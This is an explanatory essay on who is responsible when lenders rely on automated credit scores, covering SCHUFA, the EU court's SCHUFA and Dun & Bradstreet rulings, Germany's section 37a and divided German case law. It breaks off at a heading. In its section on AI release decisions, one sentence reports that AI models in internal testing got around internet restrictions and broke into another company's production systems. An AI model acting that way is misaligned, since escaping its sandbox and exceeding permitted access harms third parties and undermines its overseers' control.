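# Responsibility for decisions that rely heavily on automated scores or evaluations

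## Who makes a decision when a score does most of the work

An automated score is a number, grade or label that a machine computes for a person, a security or an AI model. Credit agencies compute scores to predict who will repay a loan, and software vendors do so to rank job applicants for employers. The scorer is the organisation that produces the score. The relying party is the bank, employer or other body that acts on it. The affected person bears the consequences, often without having chosen the scorer or knowing its name.

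A small lender has good practical reasons to rely on an agency's credit scores, because it lacks the data and staff to model the repayment habits of a whole country, and an agency that serves many lenders has both. But the more closely the lender follows the score, the harder it is to tell who decided. A score is decisive when it largely determines what the relying party does. If a lender refuses a loan because of a decisive score, most of the reasoning behind the refusal took place at the agency.

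### From data to refusal

Suppose someone in Germany applies for a bank loan soon after paying off an old debt that had gone to a collection agency. The bank asks SCHUFA, a leading German credit agency, for a score. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a paper from vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations.

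Much of a lending decision is made when the scoring model is built, long before the applicant applies. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes the usual method, though its text dates from 2007. A modeller takes a sample of past accounts, normally at least 1,000 good ones and 1,000 bad ones, plus about 750 applicants whom the lender turned down. Someone has to decide what counts as "bad", and lenders differ, though 90 days late is a common threshold. The modeller also has to guess how the rejected applicants would have behaved, since they never received loans. From perhaps hundreds of characteristics, the modeller then selects a few that separate good accounts from bad and assigns points to each possible answer. An applicant's score is the sum of those points.

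SCHUFA's current score is additive in this way, with points for twelve criteria summing to a total between 100 and 999. According to the law firm PwC Legal, one criterion gives 264 points to a person with no payment disruptions and 100 to a person who has just resolved one. The old debt therefore lowers this applicant's score by 164 points. If the other eleven criteria add 480 points (an invented figure), the total is 580 instead of the 744 a clean record would have given.

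The bank turns a score of 580 into a decision by choosing a cut-off, a score above or below which a set outcome follows. This applicant is refused if the cut-off is 600 and gets the loan if it is 550. The FDIC chapter describes the choice as a trade-off between the revenue from approving more people and the losses from approving worse risks. A bank that wants to grow can lower the cut-off and accept the losses. Some banks set a band of scores instead and have an employee review anyone who falls inside it.

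Most scores only rank people. A score of 580 means more risk than 600, but a bank cannot tell from the score alone how many borrowers at 580 will default. To learn that, it has to compare scores with actual defaults, a step called calibration. The default rate at a given score varies from one bank's customers to another's.

The refusal therefore depends on both the agency's table of points and the bank's cut-off, and a different choice by either organisation would have led to a loan. A person may never weigh the two together. Upstart (2026), a US company whose AI system lenders use to approve borrowers, reported that more than 90% of its loans involve no human intervention on its side.

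### What the applicant hears

Applicants who ask for reasons tend to get partial answers. In *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022), a model refusal letter published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, the lender tells the applicant that the application did not earn enough points for approval. The lender then says that a credit reporting agency supplied information that influenced the decision "in whole or in part", but that the agency "played no part in our decision" and cannot give specific reasons for it. The last statement also appears in the forms attached to the regulation, *Appendix C to Part 1002*.

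The letter is consistent on a charitable reading. The lender says it made the decision and lists reasons, such as too little credit experience or too many recent inquiries. The applicant cannot learn from the lender why recent inquiries should count for so much in the agency's credit score, which the lender also used. The lender refers questions about that score to whoever provided it.

SCHUFA tells consumers that its credit score is "merely a decision-making aid". It says that banks add information it does not hold, such as income, and that it cannot say which score will lead to a contract because the provider always decides. CIPL's *Decoding Responsibility in the Era of Automated Decisions* (2024), from a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies, describes a case in which SCHUFA made the same argument. A borrower who had been refused a loan asked for the logic behind a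 score, and SCHUFA declined, citing trade secrets and saying that it had only done preparatory work for the lender.

Both the bank and the agency may be telling the truth. The bank may be unable to explain the points because, as the FDIC chapter notes, vendors are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas. The agency does not know the cut-off. Between them they have a full explanation, but the applicant may never see its two parts together.

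SCHUFA calls its new score completely transparent, and anyone can now add up the twelve sets of points. Complaints that vzbv gathered from German advice centres between March and May 2026 suggest that this doesn't resolve people's difficulties with their scores. One man with more than €300,000 in liquid funds and no debts could not see why he scored 695. Another consumer asked for a review, and SCHUFA replied that the score was correct and could not be changed. A third wanted to correct the recorded age of an address but would have had to pay for an official certificate first. Advisers picked these cases because they were striking, so the cases don't show how common such problems are.

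### Who could be responsible

One view is that the lender alone is responsible. CIPL argues that financial regulators do not let a bank hand its obligations to a supplier, that the bank can buy scores from several agencies, and that agencies typically stipulate in their contracts that lenders should not decide on the score alone. Making the lender solely responsible also gives applicants one place to complain. But CIPL concedes in the same paper that it is "not uncommon" for lenders to refuse, at least as a first response, purely because of a low score. If so, the contract clause is poor evidence of how lenders decide.

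The scorer could also be treated as a decision-maker. The EU's highest court took this approach to SCHUFA in 2023. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* summarises the ruling as holding that an agency itself makes an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on its score. An advantage is that the duty to explain falls on the party that knows how the score is calculated, but the scorer's legal position then depends on how its customers use the score. A score of 580 would be a decision if the bank follows it and only information otherwise, and the agency may not know which banks follow its scores. CIPL also worries that suppliers of fraud and identity checks would be treated as making "decisions" in the same way.

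*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues for a middle course, dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. For the loan, that would plausibly make the agency answer for the accuracy of its data and the soundness of its points, and the bank for the cut-off and any exceptions. This seems the most sensible division, but it has trouble with harms that arise only from the combination of the parties' work. If an agency builds a sound model from data on ordinary borrowers and a bank applies it to people with poor credit histories, the scores are unreliable for those applicants, even though the model is fine for its original purpose and the cut-off may look prudent. The FDIC chapter puts that risk on the bank, whose management must check that any model it uses, including one it bought, suits the borrowers it lends to.

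It is also possible that nobody is held responsible in practice, whatever the rules say. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), this can happen because each company looks after the component it controls and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. Hiring can involve even more companies than lending. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) lists data vendors, model developers, platforms and employers, and finds that both technical audits and regulation tend to assume a single responsible party.

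Philosophers call a related problem the responsibility gap. As *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) recounts, Andreas Matthias started that debate by arguing that machines which learn on their own leave designers and users without the control and knowledge that responsibility requires. His argument can't fully explain the problem here, since anyone can understand a table of twelve criteria. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before AI did, through "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no single person seems to be to blame. In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands among four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic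 Society* (2022) returns to her list and concludes that societies are just as exposed today because accountability was not established then.

*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes employees who remain responsible for decisions that an automated system now shapes. These employees usually had no say in adopting the system and may only partly understand it, yet their managers expect them to work faster because of it. If they are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence points against it, their approval of a decision may involve little judgment of their own. Adensamer and colleagues call the result a "responsibility vacuum".

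### Four meanings of responsibility

Some of the disagreement over these answers is about what "responsibility" means. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated four senses: having a role, causing something, having the capacity to answer for one's acts, and being liable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer a different four, including blame for wrongdoing and the duty of public bodies to explain themselves. For decisions that rely on scores, the most useful distinction is among making the decision, owing legal duties, paying for harm, and being able to explain or reverse the outcome.

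Who made a decision is largely a question of fact, which depends on who determined the outcome and whether the bank would ever have departed from the score. Legal duties are a separate matter, because a law can place them on a party that decided nothing. For example, the agency that "played no part" according to the American refusal letter must still give the applicant a free copy of the file on request, and the applicant can dispute errors with the agency directly. Compensation for harm is also a separate question. A company can breach a duty to explain without causing a loss that anyone could claim for, and an applicant can suffer a loss, such as a failed house purchase, when no company broke a rule.

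Most applicants want someone to explain or reverse the outcome, but often no single party can do both. The agency can explain the points, but only the bank can grant the loan, and it may not be able to explain them. Adensamer and colleagues argue that a person can be held responsible for a result only if they have the skill and knowledge to question the system's output, which is a demanding standard for a loan officer with a number on a screen. Asking that officer for reasons is not the same as blaming them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes answerability, an obligation to justify and explain, from blameworthiness, which it says arises only once the answer has failed.

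SCHUFA's statement that the provider always decides may well be true, but it establishes only who made the decision. A separate argument is needed to determine whether the agency owes the applicant an explanation or money.

### The same roles when a developer releases an AI model

AI developers face a similar choice each time they finish a model. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include the study of the organisations that run the models. A release decision is the developer's decision to deploy the model, inside the company or to the public. The parts of the loan decision have rough counterparts in the release decision.

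| | Loan | Release of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Credit agency | The developer's own testers, sometimes an outside evaluator |
| Relying party | Bank | The developer's management |
| Affected person | Applicant | Users and the wider public |
| Score | Points from 100 to 999 | An evaluation result, such as the share of test tasks a model completes |
| Cut-off | The bank's minimum score | A capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards |

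The likeness is weakest in the top two rows, where one company often fills both roles. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, because the developer competes on speed and market position while also judging when its own product is too risky to release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a model early. If the developer releases a dangerous model, most of the harm may fall on strangers. A bank's incentives are better, though lopsided. It loses money when a score is too generous, so it has reason to avoid that error. It has much less reason to notice a score that is too harsh, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

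Outside evaluators could separate the two roles again, but so far they work largely on the developers' terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the companies' safety policies, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Most outside testers have also had access to the models only through an external interface and have not seen the systems in which the developer runs them. An evaluator in that position can report how a model did on its tests and can say, as justifiably as a credit agency, that somebody else made the decision.

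People harmed by a model also have less recourse than a refused borrower, who has a letter, a file and at least two companies to write to. A right to see their own file would not help them, because an evaluation result, unlike a credit score, describes the model and not the person affected. Brundage and colleagues observe that people outside AI companies carry risks they have little ability to scrutinise or contest. A decision to release a model can also be harder to reverse. A bank can reconsider a loan, and a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to copy.

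The harm can also occur before a public release. Charnock and colleagues recount that in 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face was the affected party, though it had not applied for anything.

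## How European data-protection law came to treat a credit score as a decision

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, rejected SCHUFA's argument that its customers make all the decisions. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, arose from a complaint by the borrower who had asked without success for the logic behind her score. It was the Court's first ruling on the scope of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that machines make about people without human involvement.

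### From a refused loan to Luxembourg

A lender turned down the borrower, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights.

In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020 because it found no evidence that SCHUFA had broken section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, the national rule on scoring at the time. OQ then challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, with the state of Hesse as the defendant. SCHUFA joined the case, but the lender was never a party.

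The Wiesbaden court paused the case and referred two questions to the Court of Justice, which in this procedure interprets EU law but leaves the facts and the final outcome to the national court. The first question was whether calculating a credit score "already constitutes" a decision under Article 22 if the agency sends the score to a lender that "draws strongly" on it. The second, whether EU law allowed section 31, mattered only if the answer to the first was no.

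SCHUFA argued that the Court should not answer the questions, saying that it had given OQ the information she was entitled to and had already deleted the score. The Court replied that it presumes a national court's questions about EU law to be relevant, and went on to consider the substance.

### The three conditions of Article 22

Article 22(1) applies only if there is a decision, if that decision rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

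The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court of Justice relied on recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, which says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded from this that the word is broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The argument is weak on its own, because it takes a further step to get from refusing credit, which is clearly a decision, to calculating a score that the bank has not yet read.

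The Court dealt with "solely" in a single paragraph. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's work is profiling, the GDPR's term for evaluating people by automated means from their personal data, and a machine had produced the score. For this condition, the Court looked at how the score was produced, so what happened later at the bank, including any work by a loan officer, made no difference.

The bank's conduct mattered to the third condition, because a score affects an applicant only if someone uses it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. Based on that finding, the Court held that the score, at the very least, significantly affects the applicant. Calculating a score is therefore itself a decision when the score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit.

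Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges, had recommended the same result nine months earlier in *Conclusions de l'avocat général M. Priit Pikamäe* (2023). He specified that the lender had to draw strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice", a qualification that appears in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-634/21* (2023). The judges left it out of their formal answer. The qualification would require an applicant to show how the lender usually behaves. Without it, an applicant might try to argue from one application, although the judges' own reasoning relied on what happens in almost all of them.

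### An earlier Dutch case about risk flags

The District Court of The Hague had ruled on a similar problem on 5 February 2020. The case concerned SyRI (System Risk Indication), a government system that linked records from several public bodies and produced risk reports on people whom officials might investigate for offences such as benefit fraud. A risk report did not stop anyone's benefits, since an official still had to look into the case. The court held that a report significantly affected the private life of the person it concerned, even though it had no legal effect of its own.

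The Hague court did not decide whether a SyRI report met the exact definition of an automated decision in Article 22 of the GDPR. It struck down the legislation under the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, in large part because the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, and neither the court nor the people flagged could check them. SyRI is a precursor of SCHUFA only because the court accepted that a machine's output can affect a person before any official acts on it.

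DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day the SCHUFA judgment came out, the city's data protection commissioner discussed what it meant for AI and compared credit agencies with AI systems that do preparatory work for others. The Court's formal answer covers only credit agencies and a person's ability to pay. But none of the three conditions is specific to lending, and software that ranks job applicants would seem to meet them if an employer follows the ranking closely enough.

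### The gap the Court wanted to close

The Court supported its broad reading of "decision" by arguing that a narrower one could leave applicants unable to get the logic of their scores from either the agency or the bank. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the score would be a preparatory act, and the agency would not owe the applicant the extra information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The bank might owe that information but generally does not have it.

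A lender and an agency could in effect divide a decision between them so that no one had to explain it. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

This describes the problem convincingly, but it is a less convincing reason for calling the score a decision. It shows that somebody ought to have a duty to explain the score, and a legislature could create that duty without specifying who decides, for instance by requiring lenders to obtain the explanation from the agency. But the Court had to work with the regulation as it stood, which ties the right to learn the logic to automated decision-making. If the agency made no decision, the judges had no obvious way to make it explain the score.

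### Two decisions and two decision-makers

Under the judgment, the agency is a decision-maker for the score and the bank remains one for the loan. In its question, the Wiesbaden court described both companies as controllers, the GDPR's term for organisations that determine why and how they process personal data, and the answer removes none of the lender's duties. Article 22 binds the agency "rather than just" the lender, as Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, a note from the law firm Bird & Bird.

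Whether the lender's own decision also falls under Article 22 is a separate matter, which the Court did not have to settle. It said only that "even assuming" the lender's act did, the lender could not supply the missing explanation. The possible combinations look roughly like this:

| What the bank does with the score | Position of the agency | Position of the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone below the cut-off | Makes an Article 22 decision | Makes one too |
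| An employee signs each refusal, but a low score almost always leads to one | Makes an Article 22 decision | Depends on whether the employee's part is more than a formality |
| An employee weighs the score against income and other facts, and often departs from it | Probably makes none | Probably makes none |

The judgment most changed the situation in the middle row. Before it, the bank and the agency could both have pointed to the employee's signature. The agency can no longer rely on that signature, though it may still help the bank.

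### A prohibition with three exceptions

The Court of Justice read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, even though the article is worded as a right. An agency whose customers draw strongly on its scores therefore breaks the law by calculating them, unless it can rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22(2).

Point (a) allows a decision that is necessary for a contract between the affected person and a controller. This would be awkward for an agency to rely on, since the applicant wants a contract with the bank, and the agency would have to show that the score is necessary for that contract and not merely useful. Point (c) allows decisions based on the person's explicit consent, but the GDPR requires consent to be free, and it is doubtful how free people are if they cannot get a loan any other way. That leaves point (b), which allows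 decisions authorised by EU or national law, provided that the law also lays down suitable measures to protect people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

Article 22(3) gives people subject to decisions under points (a) and (c) at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The Court held that a national law under point (b) must provide the same safeguards. Drawing on recital 71, it added that such a law must require the controller to use appropriate statistical procedures, keep the risk of error low, correct inaccuracies, secure the data and prevent discrimination. Article 22(4) bars the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, in these decisions except in narrow cases.

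Even when an exception applies, the processing must respect the general principles in Article 5, such as accuracy, and have one of the lawful bases in Article 6, as all processing of personal data must. Credit agencies often rely on the "legitimate interests" basis, which requires them to weigh their interests against the rights of the person concerned. The Court said that national legislatures may not add their own rules to this basis or fix the result of the weighing in advance.

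The Wiesbaden court thought section 31 was the only German provision that could authorise SCHUFA's scoring under point (b), but doubted that it was sufficient, because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data-law site, Pikamäe considered such national rules contrary to EU law. The Court of Justice left Wiesbaden to decide whether section 31 was compatible with EU law, but said that if it was not, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and would automatically breach the prohibition.

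### What an explanation must contain

Once an agency makes an automated decision, the affected person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The Court of Justice defined that phrase on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), which it had put on hold until it decided SCHUFA.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. When CK asked for the reasons, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied made her credit standing look very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. The city authorities in Vienna then declined to enforce the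 ruling because, in their view, the agency had done enough, although it had given her no new information.

CK went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert said CK should receive, among other things, her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

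The Court of Justice confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced for them. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Providing a complex formula or a detailed account of every computational step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. The duty applies in full even when the system is complex. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

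That suggestion is easy to apply to the new score SCHUFA introduced in March 2026. The applicant with the recently settled debt can use the published points to see how many they lost because of it and check whether the debt is recorded correctly. A table of points is a better explanation than the Court asked for in 2025 and far more than OQ received, but it does not include the bank's cut-off.

The judgment also limited the defence of trade secrecy, on which SCHUFA had relied against OQ. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would endanger a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this. An agency that believes it has a secret to protect must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025),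 later wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the judgment.

### Objections to the ruling

One criticism of the SCHUFA judgment is that it depends heavily on a single finding of fact. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, notes that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks do, so "a factual finding" makes the score a decision. The Court had no power to test that finding, and its judgment contains no figures on how often banks refuse loans or how many applicants with low scores get them. The finding also covers only low scores. A bank might refuse nearly everyone below 600 and still look carefully at everyone above. Even a refusal rate close to 100% would not quite prove that the score caused the refusals, because people with low scores may also have low incomes or heavy debts, for which the bank would have refused them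 anyway.

This limits the ruling's reach more than it undermines the reasoning. The Court said what follows if a lender draws strongly on a score. Another agency, or SCHUFA with another kind of customer, can still try to show that its clients do not rely on scores that heavily, and national courts have since had to work out what counts as proof.

SCHUFA welcomed the judgment and pointed out that it already advised its customers not to make the score the sole basis of a legally binding decision. But the judgment's test is whether the customer draws strongly on the score, and a bank can follow SCHUFA's advice and still do that. For example, it can check every applicant's income but refuse almost everyone whose score is low.

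A better argument for SCHUFA would be that it cannot control what banks do. A bank could start following the score closely without telling the agency, and it is odd for the agency to break a prohibition because of a bank's choice. But an agency can ask its customers how they use the scores, write conditions into its contracts, and check that customers keep to them. Or it can assume that some customers will follow the score closely and comply with Article 22 in every case. This costs more, but the agency doesn't have to guess how each customer uses the score.

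The word "solely" causes a different difficulty, which Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a comment from a London barristers' chambers, calls a long-standing concern. The worry is that a company could escape the rule by having a person approve what the machine proposes. The Court closed that escape for agencies by applying "solely" to the calculation of the score. As a result, the word now excludes very little on the scorer's side, since computers produce practically every score without human involvement. The limit instead depends on the phrase "draws strongly", which does not appear in Article 22. The Court accepted that reliance in "almost all cases" is enough, but did not otherwise say how strong the reliance must be. The European Commission has since proposed rewording the article.

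A defender of the judgment can answer that if a loan officer's signature had been enough to take the whole process outside Article 22, the prohibition would have protected people mainly against companies that failed to hire someone to sign. That seems right, though it justifies a broad rule more than this particular wording.

### Germany's answer, section 37a

The German government wanted a secure legal basis for scoring. A bill that the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, printed in 2024 cited the judgment and proposed replacing section 31 with a new section 37a, but it did not become law. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), a consumer credit statute dated 12 May 2026, later made this change, which took effect on 20 November 2026.

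The new section first exempts two kinds of score from the right in Article 22(1). One predicts a person's future behaviour, for use in a decision about a contract with that person. The other is a credit agency's estimate of someone's ability and willingness to pay, based partly on information about debts. The exemption covers those who create a score as well as those who use it, which corrects the defect the Wiesbaden court saw in section 31.

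The exemption does not cover scores of minors or scores that use sensitive data, age, sex, name, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or address data. The old law had allowed address data as long as it was not the only input and the person received notice. Any other data must be demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method, and nobody may process the resulting scores for other purposes. An unpaid debt counts only if it falls into one of five groups, which include debts confirmed by a court and debts the debtor did not dispute after two written reminders and a warning that a credit agency might take them into account.

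Anyone who creates such a score must, on request, tell the person scored which data and criteria went into it, the relative weight of the most influential criteria, what the score means and who received it. The person can also contest a decision based on the score, put their point of view and have a human decide. The act lets consumer associations enforce section 37a through injunctions, so enforcement does not depend entirely on individuals like OQ spending years in court.

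The same act gave lenders new duties. If a credit check for an ordinary consumer loan includes automated processing of personal data, even if the check is not solely automated, the applicant can ask for a person to step in, for an explanation of the logic and its effect on the decision, and for a review. A lender that refuses a consumer loan because of an agency's information must promptly tell the applicant so and disclose the information it received. An applicant refused with a score of 580 can now ask SCHUFA about the weights and ask the bank how the score affected its decision. The bank may have to go back to the agency to answer properly, which is the kind of duty the Court of Justice could not create by interpretation.

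### Does section 37a satisfy Article 22(2)(b)?

The section compares fairly well with the Court's list of safeguards. It expressly authorises scoring, excludes sensitive data, requires a sound statistical method and bans several inputs that could lead to discrimination. It contains no express duty to keep errors low, but another part of the act requires agencies to keep their data on ordinary consumer loans accurate and up to date, and the GDPR's general duty of accuracy applies in any case.

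The reach of section 37a is harder to defend. Article 22(2)(b) lets a member state authorise decisions that Article 22 would otherwise forbid. If a lender gives a score little weight, there is no such decision to authorise, yet the conditions of section 37a apply to every score of the two kinds, however little anyone relies on it. This broad scope is convenient for an agency that cannot see how its customers use its scores. It also looks like the kind of extra national rule on "legitimate interests" that the Court ruled out. Bitkom's *Änderungen am Entwurf eines ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatengesetzes* (2024), which the digital industry's association entered in the parliament's lobby register, objected that the earlier draft clearly exceeded the powers in Article 22(2)(b). CRIF's *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), from a competitor of SCHUFA, called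 parts of the draft contrary to EU law. Both organisations have a commercial interest in looser rules, but the objection about scope seems to apply to the enacted text as well.

The flat bans on certain data can be challenged on similar grounds. When the Court barred member states from fixing the weighing of interests in advance, it cited Breyer, a 2016 case in which it had faulted a German rule restricting the use of data. The government can reply that Article 22(2)(b) requires safeguards and that a ban on scoring people by age or address is one. That reply is strong for scores that lenders follow closely but weak for other scores. Bitkom (2026) complained in particular about the ban on address data, which had no exceptions, and said the wording then under discussion did not achieve its aim of legal certainty, but the ban stayed in.

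That ban may affect SCHUFA's new score, which at its launch in March 2026 counted how long a person had lived at their current address. The act does not define address data, so it is unclear whether the term covers only where people live or also how long they have lived there.

It is also unclear whether the right to a human decision covers the score itself. Section 37a grants that right for a decision "based on" a score, which most naturally means the bank's decision on the loan. After the SCHUFA judgment, however, the score is a decision too, and the Court requires any national law authorising it to provide for human intervention against the score as well. If the right covers only the bank's decision, the agency's authorisation lacks a required safeguard. A court could fix this by reading "decision" in section 37a as broadly as the Court of Justice read it in Article 22. Someone at SCHUFA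 would then have to reconsider a contested score rather than simply reply that it was correct.

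## How courts establish that a score was decisive

Since the SCHUFA judgment, a credit agency's duties have depended on how strongly a lender draws on its score. A refused applicant has little way of knowing this, because they cannot see the lender's software or the case handler's notes, and asking may not help. In an early complaint by noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, an electricity supplier said it had turned a customer away solely because of a low score from the agency CRIF. CRIF replied that it had not carried out a credit assessment and that the supplier alone had made the decision.

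In a civil case, the party who must prove a fact loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about a lender's internal process is usually inconclusive, so the rule on who must prove the score's influence can determine the outcome. German courts disagreed about that rule for more than two years. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a review on a payments-law site, found the case law divided two years after the SCHUFA judgment. The Wiesbaden court had still not given its final ruling in OQ's case.

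### Courts that inferred reliance

Among Germany's regional courts (Landgerichte), which hear larger civil claims at first instance, Leipzig required the least proof from claimants. In May 2024, according to PayTechLaw, it held that Article 22 applies even if there is only an abstract risk that a score will be decisive. By that reasoning, a claimant can win without showing a single refusal. The court barred SCHUFA from calculating and passing on scores by automated means.

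The claimant in LG Bamberg's *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025) said he had repaid bank loans on time for almost 30 years, but that banks began turning him down in 2022. SCHUFA's report on him listed no payment problems but gave him a base score of 9.91 out of 100. The court inferred that lenders rely heavily on such scores from the fact that they pay for them, reasoning that nobody pays for information that plays no part in a decision. It also cited letters from several banks, only some of which concerned this claimant. SCHUFA objected that lenders also look at income and assets. The court thought that likely, but said a score can be decisive without being the only reason. It awarded €1,000 and forbade SCHUFA to score him by solely automated means.

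The court inferred too much from the fact that banks pay for scores. Payment shows that a score is relevant, but not that it is decisive, because banks also pay for property valuations that may never change a decision.

LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), from a month later, is better supported because the court went through SCHUFA's list of enquiries with the claimant one by one and asked what had happened each time. She had applied to several banks for consumer loans of roughly €2,500 to €3,000. All had refused, and some of the refusals mentioned her SCHUFA score. The court left out her own bank because SCHUFA had not sent it a score.

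For the other enquiries, the court applied a rebuttable presumption that the score had decisive influence, which SCHUFA could overturn with evidence. It based this presumption on SCHUFA's central place in German lending and, again, on the fact that customers pay. It added that a lender in mass business would be highly unusual if it looked at an application again after a bad SCHUFA report. The court thought that even a good report might be only one factor among several for larger loans.

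SCHUFA replied that it had no knowledge of the refusals. The court doubted that this answer was permissible, since SCHUFA has contracts with the banks and could have asked them. It ordered SCHUFA to explain the scores it had sent for 19 enquiries by stating, for each piece of data, what the score would have been without it. The court also awarded the claimant €3,000 for the feeling of powerlessness she had described, although it thought a lawful procedure might well have ended no better for her. Her own bank's refusal supports this view, because that bank turned her down without a SCHUFA score and others might have done the same.

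### Courts that demanded evidence

The higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg took the opposite line in advisory orders, in which judges announce that they intend to reject an appeal as hopeless. In OLG München's *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025), the claimant had not named one failed contract. The judges said that national courts must check case by case whether a lender's decision depended on the score, and they doubted that it usually does, because German law tells lenders to consider income, assets and collateral as well. (How much room those rules leave for small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers is disputed, according to PayTechLaw.)

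The Munich judges also thought the claimant's past payment defaults could explain refusals. SCHUFA sends lenders the underlying records along with the score, and a bank that sees a serious default may refuse on that ground alone. The judges thought a score matters most when the lender has no concrete information about how someone pays. Another panel of the same court repeated most of this reasoning in July, in OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025).

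The fullest statement of the strict view is OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025). The claimant had two payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors, and the agency had told banks that his chance of meeting his obligations was below 4%. He argued from common experience that people with such scores get no credit, but the judges wanted evidence of the banks' actual reasons. German courts can require a defendant to set out facts that only the defendant can know. The judges declined to do so here because the agency had no more insight into the banks' decisions than the claimant did. He lost because he could not supply the evidence himself.

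OLG Nürnberg argued more persuasively against Leipzig's test. An agency can never rule out that some customer will follow its score closely. If that abstract risk were enough, the Court of Justice's condition that the lender "draws strongly" on the score would exclude almost nothing.

The courts disagreed about the legal standard as well as the proof. OLG München asked whether the lender still exercised any discretion of its own, or whether anything besides the score influenced the decision. LG Bamberg accepted that a score could be decisive even if other factors mattered too. Evidence that satisfies the Bamberg court could therefore fail in Munich even if the facts are undisputed.

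The cases also differed more than the results suggest. The Bayreuth claimant could point to refusals in 19 enquiries, while the first Munich claimant could point to none. The Nuremberg claimant relied mainly on two refusals, for an overdraft and a property loan, and the agency said it had sent those banks only records, not a score. The Bayreuth court would have excluded both from its list.

### The Federal Court of Justice in October 2026

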